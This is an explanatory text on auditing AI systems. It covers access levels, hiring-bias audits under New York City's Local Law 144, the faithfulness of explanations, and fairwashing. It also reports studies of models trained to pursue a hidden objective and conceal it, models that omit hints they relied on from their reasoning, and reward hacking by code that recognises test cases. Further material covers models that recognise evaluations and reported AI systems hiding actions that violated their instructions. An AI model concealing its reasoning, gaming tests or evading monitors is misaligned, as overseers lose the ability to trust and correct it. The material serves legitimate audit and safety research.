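Recent guidance agrees on most of what agents' logs should contain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to capture inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. The companies that deploy agents should protect the logs from tampering, and where several agents work together, whoever coordinates them should keep the trail coherent. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) adds human approvals, overrides and corrections. (A reasoning trace is good evidence of what a model wrote before it acted, and weaker evidence of why it acted.)

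Legal requirements vary by field. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), vehicle software must already meet rules on end-to-end traceability, but no equivalent rules apply to agents in power systems, robotics and communication networks. The paper predicts that the first requirement to cover several of these fields will probably come only after an accident.

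### What different kinds of access reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, she can only send the system inputs and look at its outputs. With white-box access, she can also examine the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and internal activity, and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers the code, training data, documentation, details of how people use the model and the developer's own test results.

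Queries are a good way to show that a fault exists, since one bad output is enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always have at least query access. With queries, auditors can test the actual system rather than a description of it, and try out situations that have not yet come up. Queries also work on any kind of model and carry less risk than stronger forms of access.

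But auditors can't easily rule out a fault with queries, because nobody can try every input. Queries also don't reveal which part of a system produced a response. If a chatbot refuses to help with a dangerous request, the model may have declined or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. If it was the filter, someone who steals the model without it could get the dangerous answer. A developer who knows what the auditor will ask can also train the system to pass without fixing the underlying flaw.

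An auditor with access to a model's weights can search for faults much more efficiently, because she can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure instead of guessing. She can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples to see whether a dangerous ability is still there. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which such retraining almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures.

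A model's internal activity can sometimes provide evidence that something is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit a user's politics. With queries alone, she can compare its answers to users who say they are conservative or liberal, and hope that her examples are typical. With internal access, she can also try to train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If no classifier can do it, that is stronger evidence that the answers don't depend on the user's politics, although these methods are still imperfect. Even if she understood the weights completely, she would not know which customers a company uses the model on, or what cut-off it applies to the scores.

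An auditor needs documents and access to staff. Examining training data can reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for, and researchers have found hateful and child-abuse material in widely used datasets this way. Records of how a developer built a model may show that the people who rated its answers were an unrepresentative group, which suggests where to look for bias. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audits of the companies building the most advanced models also draw on staff interviews and records of how the company makes safety decisions. These can show what a company knew about a fault and when. Interviews and records only describe the system, so an auditor has to check them against its behaviour.

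Companies have reasons to prefer audits that rely on queries. While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. How much access an auditor gets should depend on the claim being audited. Queries may be enough to check a claim about typical accuracy, but checking that a model has no dangerous abilities calls for access to its weights, and checking that its developer trained it only on licensed text calls for access to the training data.

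The companies' more reasonable worry is that auditors might leak the model or trade secrets. To reduce that risk, an auditor can analyze the model on the developer's own servers without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employs more than 300 inspectors who work on site at nuclear facilities.

### A hiring audit

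Suppose an employer's system selects 60 of 100 applicants from group A for interviews and 40 of 100 from group B. Auditors commonly divide the lower selection rate by the higher one to get an impact ratio, here 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, which US agencies have long used, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 0.8, the system would have had to select 48 people from group B.

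The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called this "merely a rule of thumb", and it ignores sample size. If the system had selected 6 of 10 applicants from group A and 4 of 10 from group B, the ratio would also be 0.67. But if every applicant had a 50% chance of selection, a gap at least that wide would occur about half the time. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap of 20 or more would occur less than 1% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation.

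Calculating the ratio also requires knowing which group people belong to. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculate how far missing answers could change the ratio. Suppose another 20 applicants didn't state their group. If all 20 belonged to group B and the system rejected them, group B's rate would be 40 of 120, or 33%, and the ratio would fall to 0.56. If the system selected them all, the rate would be 60 of 120, or 50%, and the ratio would rise to 0.83. These are extreme cases, but 20 missing answers can make it unclear whether the system meets the four-fifths rule.

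Even a reliable ratio of 0.67 doesn't show why the groups' selection rates differ or whether the difference is unlawful. Perhaps the system penalises gaps in employment, which are more common in group B. The auditor would then need to know whether such gaps predict job performance, which can't be determined from the selection figures.

### A safety test with no failures

Suppose a developer claims that its customer-service agent does not reveal one customer's details to another. An auditor makes 300 independent attempts to get it to do so, and all of them fail. How strongly does this support the developer's claim?

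If the agent gives way with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it withstands all 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so if the agent never gives way, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than about 1%. When there are no failures in *n* trials, this upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, so she would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower it to one in a thousand.

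A bound of 1% may be too weak, because an agent that faced a million such attempts a day could give way nearly 10,000 times a day and still be consistent with the test result. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the auditor wrote 30 questions and tried ten trivial rewordings of each, she may have had only about 30 independent trials, which would put the bound near 10%.

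The most important limit is that the bound applies only to conditions like those she tested. If all her attempts were in English, she can conclude little from the result about attempts in Polish. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who keeps trying new tricks until one works, or a backdoor, which is a fault someone has planted to appear only after a particular trigger. Casper and colleagues note that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

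### From finding to correction

A finding is useful only if readers know what it covers, so the auditor should report the version she tested, her access and her methods. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting companies correct factual errors in the findings but not influence the conclusions. They also want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change, because a model update can make an accurate report misleading within days.

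An auditor's access to a model affects how well the developer can fix the faults she finds. If she could only send queries, she can give the developer a list of bad outputs. The developer can then train the model not to repeat them, but this may leave the cause in place. If she had enough access to trace the fault to a part of the model or a batch of training data, the developer can target the repair there. Either way, someone has to retest the model afterwards, preferably with new examples, because it may have learned to handle only the old ones.

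### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has tried to make such audits compulsory for automated hiring and promotion tools through Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on July 5, 2023.

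An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. The audit reports impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.3 would meet the publication requirement, though it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

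The law's greatest weakness is its scope. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* objected that the draft rules defined the tools too narrowly. Under the final wording, an employer whose software ranks every applicant can say that a recruiter gives the ranking no more weight than the CV, and decide for itself that the law doesn't apply. It doesn't have to publish that decision.

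This makes compliance almost impossible to measure from outside. *Null Compliance* systematically searched employers' websites and found 13 distinct audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, according to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues. It could not treat missing documents as violations, because any of the other employers might have decided that it had no tool within the definition. The paper calls this situation "null compliance".

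Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching between July 2023 and November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report suggests that more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applicants, but such software doesn't always score people, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Some employers erased old results by posting each new audit at the same web address as the last one.

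The audits had many of the defects already described. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. In 83%, some applicants' race or sex was missing. If those applicants resembled the others, 28% of the impact ratios were below 0.8, but under the extreme assumptions in the hiring example, 70% could have been. Without version numbers, the researchers often could not tell whether a change between 2023 and 2024 reflected a new tool or new applicants.

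The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. When real data are too scarce, auditors may use test data. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit couldn't show anything about how the tool treats people.

For tools that score applicants, the audit compares how many people in each group score above the median. Employers often use a different cut-off. If a company interviews only the top tenth, two groups could score above the median at the same rate while hardly anyone from one of them gets an interview.

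Enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the review, the Comptroller judged the enforcement system "ineffective". The city had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential ones. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. (They write for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the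 law.)

The department relied mainly on complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources when the law passed, and had not received many complaints. But complaints would likely be few whether or not employers obeyed the law, because an applicant learns about a tool mainly from the employer's notice, and an employer that ignores the law, or decides it is exempt, doesn't send one.

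The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert published that November, describes a department that has since gained a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and staff, and a research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. A better-staffed department could catch employers that publish poor audits or fail to publish required ones. Unless the city widens the definition of these tools, though, the department can do little about an employer that has correctly concluded that its tool falls outside it.

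## Checking whether explanations are true of the model

Suppose the phone company tells the woman in writing that her short credit history decided the outcome of her application. The explanation is clear and plausible, but it could be false, and the company's logs would record only her score, not what produced it. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output. An unfaithful explanation may lead the woman to fix the wrong thing and an auditor to stop looking too soon.

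### Explanations made after the fact

People can explain an opaque model by fitting a simpler, readable one, such as a short list of if-then rules, to its decisions on many cases. They then report the rules' fidelity, which is the share of cases on which the rules and the model agree. High fidelity shows that the rules predict the model's decisions well, but not that the model uses those rules to make them.

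Suppose the phone company's model refuses everyone from certain postcodes and accepts everyone else. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 live in those postcodes. Of these, 190 have less than two years of credit history, as do ten applicants from elsewhere. An analyst who fits a rule without looking at postcodes might well produce "refuse anyone with less than two years of credit history". This rule gives a different result from the model for only 20 people: ten in the postcodes with longer histories and ten elsewhere with short ones. Its fidelity is 98%, yet credit history plays no part in the model. If the woman waits two years and applies again from the same address, the company will refuse her again.

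Language models can explain their answers without a second model. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps that precedes the answer, and a reader can check the steps for a mistake or a bad motive. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the mechanisms that produce the answer. The steps may not match those mechanisms because they are themselves output. For example, a model may rely partly on a cue in the question that the steps never mention.

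### Changing something to see whether the output moves

If credit history made the difference, lengthening it on an otherwise identical application should change the decision, and changing the postcode should not. In the example, a longer history doesn't change the decision and a new postcode gets the woman her contract, so the explanation fails both tests. An auditor who can send queries can run these tests without seeing the model's code.

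A tester can also alter a model's chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting models' reasoning short and inserting errors into it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts that models could still reach the correct answer. If a model gives the same answer without the steps that supposedly led to it, it probably didn't need those steps.

Another test is to ask a model the same comparison in both directions. Suppose it answers "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, answers "yes" again when the rivers are swapped, and gives a coherent argument each time. The two arguments can't both be the real basis for its answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* studied such inconsistencies on standard benchmarks, without planting misleading cues. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than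 others, but not entirely faithful.

These tests can mislead. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with a short credit history or a low income, and an applicant has both. Lengthening only her credit history in the test will not change the decision, even though the short history was enough for the model to refuse her, so a tester has to vary factors together as well as separately. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports a deeper objection from Parcalabescu and Frank, that existing tests of a language model's explanations can be seen as measuring whether its outputs are consistent with one another rather than how it works inside.

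### Hints that models follow without mentioning

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models that followed a hint mentioned it in their stated reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young extended the experiment to 12 models whose weights anyone can download in *Lie to Me* (2026).

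Young used 498 questions, 300 on general academic subjects and 198 on graduate-level science. Each model answered every question once without a hint and six more times with a different hint each time. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer, which Young had picked at random. A hint counted as influential if the model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then read the reasoning and judged whether it acknowledged relying on the hint.

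One hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. It seldom worked, and Young left it out of the main results. The other five hints changed 10,276 answers.

| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
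| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

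Models disclosed hints that involved breaking rules more often than they disclosed social pressure. This is a problem in everyday use, because people often put social pressure into their questions. A doctor may mention the diagnosis she suspects and get back clinical reasoning that supports it. If her suggestion decided the answer and the reasoning leaves that out, she will mistake the agreement for an independent second opinion.

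The percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly double its score in the earlier one. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. Young also tried a second scoring method that accepted certain keywords as acknowledgment and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of language models. On the professor hint, this method gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% under the first. A model can mention the professor and then present its answer as the result of independent work, and the two methods treat such responses differently. Some answers may also have moved to the hinted option for reasons unrelated to the hint. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models and hints within a study than for measuring how honest any model is.

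Readers who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the reasoning. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but short answers to multiple-choice questions leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

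### What silence in a chain of thought is worth

A model's reasoning may not mention a forbidden factor that affected its decision. Suppose nationality affects 100 of a lender's 1,000 refusals, and the model's reasoning mentions it in 70 of them. An auditor who reads everything finds those 70, but 30 of the other 930 refusals (3.2%) also depend on nationality. If the reasoning mentions it in only 25 of the 100, she finds 25, and 75 of the other 975 (7.7%) depend on it. In both cases she learns that the lender has a problem, but she can't assure any applicant whose refusal doesn't mention nationality that it played no part.

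This assumes that acknowledgment is a matter of chance, and it may not be. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Chen and colleagues found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models mentioned them less than 2% of the time. If a model never mentions nationality, reading more of its traces won't reveal that nationality influenced its answers.

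Stated reasoning can still be useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose endorsers include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, recommends monitoring it alongside other safety methods, while granting that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. The paper also warns that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile, and the newest models show signs of this. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

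### Fairwashing

Sometimes an organisation wants its explanation to mislead. Fairwashing is promoting the false impression that a model is fair, for example with an explanation that hides a discriminatory rule. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that lends mostly to one demographic group for no good reason. The bank tells a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with twice the income, when it could have told her that she would have got it if she had belonged to that group.

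The bank's statement may even be true. Usually, many different changes would have reversed a decision, and the bank chooses which to mention. A test that doubles her income would then confirm the explanation. Only a test that changes her group, which the bank never mentioned, would reveal the preference. Until someone runs that test, she has no grounds to contest the refusal.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that a company could automate the search for a flattering explanation. Their program, LaundryML, generates many short lists of rules that imitate a model and gives each list a penalty:

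(1 − *β*) × disagreement with the model + *β* × unfairness + *λ* × number of rules

Unfairness here is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. A larger *β* puts more weight on looking fair, and *λ* keeps the list short. The company then picks a low-penalty list that suits it.

In one trial, a model used 1994 US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The rate of favourable predictions differed between men and women by 13 percentage points. The researchers chose a rule list that agreed with the model in 90.8% of cases but showed a gap of only 5.8 points. A separate tool ranked gender second in importance for the model and last for the rule list. The method worked less well on data about reoffending, where the chosen list showed a racial gap of 8 points, compared with the model's 17, but agreed with the model in only 74.8% of cases.

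Explaining one decision at a time was easier. The researchers looked at 2,634 women who had received the unfavourable prediction and who resembled people the model treated unequally. For each of them, the program found rules that gave the same result as the model and showed no gap among similar people.

An explanation can agree with a system on 90% of decisions and still hide a disparity between groups. The hiring system in the earlier example selected 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. A rule list meant to explain the system could match it on everyone except 20 rejected applicants from group B, whom the list would select. The list would agree with the system on 180 of 200 applicants, but it would select 60 from each group.

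Such explanations are hard to detect. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that a misleading explanation could also rationalise unfair decisions about new people, and that the technique carried over from one model to another. They propose calculating the range of unfairness among all the explanations that fit a model closely. If some show almost no unfairness and others show a great deal, a good fit gives an auditor no reason to believe the flattering ones.

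An auditor who has the model's real decisions can avoid the problem by ignoring the rule list and measuring the gap in the decisions themselves. Fairwashing is more dangerous to people who see only the explanation, such as an applicant who receives a letter or a regulator who relies on the company's summary. They might have been suspicious if the company had refused to explain itself.

### An audit of a model with a hidden objective

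A developer can also fail to notice what its own model has learned. Marks and colleagues deliberately built a hidden fault into a model to study whether auditors could find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). The fault concerned the reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training so that the language model learns to produce high-scoring ones. Reward models have biases, and a language model can learn to exploit them instead of giving good answers.

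*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in two stages. The model first learned from documents about an invented research paper, supposedly from Oxford, which listed 52 biases that all reward models were said to share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught it to act on 47 of these biases while concealing that it was doing so. An auditor who noticed chocolate in an odd recipe would have found only a symptom of the underlying cause, which was that the model was pursuing whatever it had learned reward models favour.

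Four teams investigated without knowing any of this. Three could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send queries and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label a component by looking at the text that activates it.

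The result supports giving auditors more than query access, but it can't show how much they gained from looking inside the model, because the successful teams also had the training data. Later work suggests that the data mattered a lot. Bricken and colleagues repeated the audit with AI agents in place of people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the invented documents but failed with one trained on text without them. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating documents.

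### Comparing tools on many models

One model is a small sample for testing audit tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours include inventing citations, flattering users and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers built four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it (sample conversations, or documents describing it) with two ways of training the model not to disclose it.

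The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with a model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each audit, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, none of which used the model's internals, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Each used a second AI model to write many prompts for an unusual kind of query, such as having the target continue raw text or write the user's next message. One target had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the agent had this target write users' messages, the target wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent tested how it treated people from different companies.

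Tools for examining a model's internals had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone and 15 of 16 with each of two prompting tools.

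Part of the problem was the agent's poor use of good evidence. One target cheated on programming tasks by writing code that recognised the test cases. The sparse autoencoder picked up components related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might have done better with the same tool.

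These results don't show that querying a public chatbot is sufficient. Ordinary chat products generally don't let people have the model write the user's turn or force the opening words of a reply, as the best tools did. Even with such tools, the agent rarely did much better than with chat alone on the hardest models, where its average success rate was 22.2%. The models may also be easier to audit than real ones, because the researchers deliberately trained each behaviour into them, and such narrow training can leave easily detected traces.

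### Translating internal activity into text

Sparse autoencoders leave a lot of interpretation to the auditor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a tool that produces sentences instead. At each word, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers. One copy of the model turns the list into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the text alone. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, written for general readers, describes an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect.

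Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation. The tools often made false claims about the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, one explanation included a source that wasn't in the passage. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred across several words. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, because nobody has a similar way to check claims about the model's reasoning.

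To test the explanations, the researchers changed the model's internal activity and watched the output. In one small test, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number, but its background instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the tool's explanations of its internal activity did. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in an explanation, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity at a single point. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change. This is good evidence that the explanation had identified something that influenced the answer. A similar edit, meant to switch a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

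The tool has produced useful leads in real audits. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's explanations kept referring to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

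The explanations can also cast doubt on other tests. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so 300 failed attempts to extract a customer's details would be weaker evidence of safety. In ten of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, the tool found signs in more than 5% of transcripts that the model recognised a test. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it recognised one. For comparison, the tool flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. These rates show which evaluations look artificial to the model, but they aren't estimates of how often it recognises a test. On one evaluation, the tool found fewer signs than appeared in the model's own written reasoning.

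Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model with the hidden objective. AI agents with the new tool could find the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But when the agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, a plain search did well and the new tool added nothing. Agents with all the training data did worse than agents with only those documents, because they spent most of their time searching the later stages, where such faults usually start. A tool that reads internal activity may therefore be a partial substitute for the training data when an auditor can get the model's weights but not the data.

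### Monitors in use

An audit before release can't catch everything a model will do later, so developers also monitor models in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

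Internal activity can supply some of that evidence even when nobody translates it into text. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers of internal activity, that detect when a model is gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task. The probes are fast enough to use in real time. (Goodfire sells interpretability tools.) A probe can flag a suspicious action with little computation, but someone has to decide in advance what it should detect.

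Research teams have changed their plans accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to practical problems whose solutions it could measure. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitoring for misbehaviour that never shows up in a model's written reasoning and tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause.

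Real incidents are part of the reason for this change. According to Lindsey, Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to hide actions that violated their instructions, and investigators often need to know what was happening inside a model when it acted. Lindsey also thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors of models' internal activity, because models may put less of their reasoning into words as they become more capable.

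## Outside auditors and what the public gets to see

The teams that found the hidden objective could look inside the model because its developer let them. Developers generally decide which outsiders may examine their systems and how much those outsiders may publish. People affected by a system's decisions cannot examine it themselves or choose who examines it on their behalf.

### Explaining power to the people under it

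A phone company's refusal affects one customer. But if most lenders and landlords bought their scores from the same agency, its rules would help settle who in the country could borrow money or rent a flat. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that such power needs more than good results to be acceptable. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. New or newly intense power over people is permissible only if its holders use it by proper procedures (legitimacy) and are the right people to hold it (authority). Otherwise it threatens people's liberty, their standing as equals and their ability to govern themselves together.
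2. Power that governs a community must also meet a publicity requirement: reasonably competent members must be able to determine that it is legitimate and has proper authority.
3. They can determine this only if the powerful can explain how they make decisions.
4. So at least some duties to explain are democratic duties.

On this argument, the agency owes an explanation to the whole community, including people it has never scored. A letter telling one woman about her credit history would not fulfill that duty, because it could leave her with no idea who set the agency's rules or how.

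Some philosophers reject step 2. They think a government can be legitimate even if people of ordinary ability can't tell that it is, much as a trial can be fair even if the spectators can't tell. If they are right, secrecy doesn't make the agency's power illegitimate. There is still a practical reason for openness, because secrecy prevents people from telling good government from bad.

Step 3 also leaves open whether people must follow the explanation themselves or may rely on a competent person who has checked it, as shareholders rely on an accountant. Hardly any advanced AI system will meet the first standard, but a good audit might be enough for the second.

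Talia Gillis and Josh Simons argue, in line with the second reading, that institutions should justify the design choices behind their systems to oversight bodies with the power to act on the answers. The credit agency, for example, decided to predict missed payments within one year instead of three, and chose the cut-off. An applicant who learns what made the difference in her case won't learn why the agency made those choices, and she couldn't change them if she did. An oversight body could ask what the alternatives were and order the agency to adopt one. The public would then need to know that the body was doing its job.

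### What disclosure gives away

Some information about AI systems is too dangerous or private to publish. Training data can contain personal details, and security findings can help attackers. In October 2026, for instance, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reported on a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The two testers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities. A full account of any that had not been fixed would have shown attackers how to exploit them.

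Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Instead, it offers outside evaluators deep access and asks them to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Brundage and colleagues add that publication wouldn't be enough, since many of the details mean little without an expert to interpret them.

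A confidential audit avoids these harms, but the public can't see the evidence and has to trust that the auditor asked for the right things, understood them and reported honestly. The audit also gives attackers another place to steal secrets from. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, then probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

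A middle course is to publish as much of the evidence as possible along with the verdict. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues for this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Outsiders will have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they shouldn't also have to trust the evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. Published evidence lets AI companies learn safety methods from one another, which is difficult to arrange privately between competitors. It brings in scientists who don't stand to gain from faster development. It also shows which evaluators are competent, so a company can't easily get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra grants that perfect openness isn't achievable. METR's report on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents included an appendix on methods, but not the prompts or code behind the analysis.

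### Four levels of assurance

The claim that an auditor checked something can mean many different things, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit of an advanced AI company deserves. At each higher level, auditors keep the access they had at the level below and gain more.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What she could still miss |
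|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, by query, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some internals of key systems; safety documents, incident records and staff from several departments | Faults in whatever she didn't sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
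| 3: high | Several years | All models and training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company; hardware and premises, at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

At level 1, an auditor accepts most of what the company tells her without checking it. She might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, she reruns some of the company's tests and checks that the model she examined is the one customers use. These checks are enough to catch careless work, or a company that reported only its most flattering results.

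The higher levels also protect against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor correctly assesses one part of a system but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, a company's public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal model with wider permissions is not. A product's safeguards also do little good if thieves can copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded server and run the model without them.

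Deception needs a level of its own because random sampling, though a reasonable defence against carelessness, assumes that the company has given the auditor a complete list of its systems. Suppose a company runs 200 systems and an auditor picks 20 at random. If ten of the 200 lack proper safeguards, she has about a 66% chance of picking at least one. If only one lacks them, her chance falls to 10%. If the company leaves that system off the list, her chance is zero, however large her sample.

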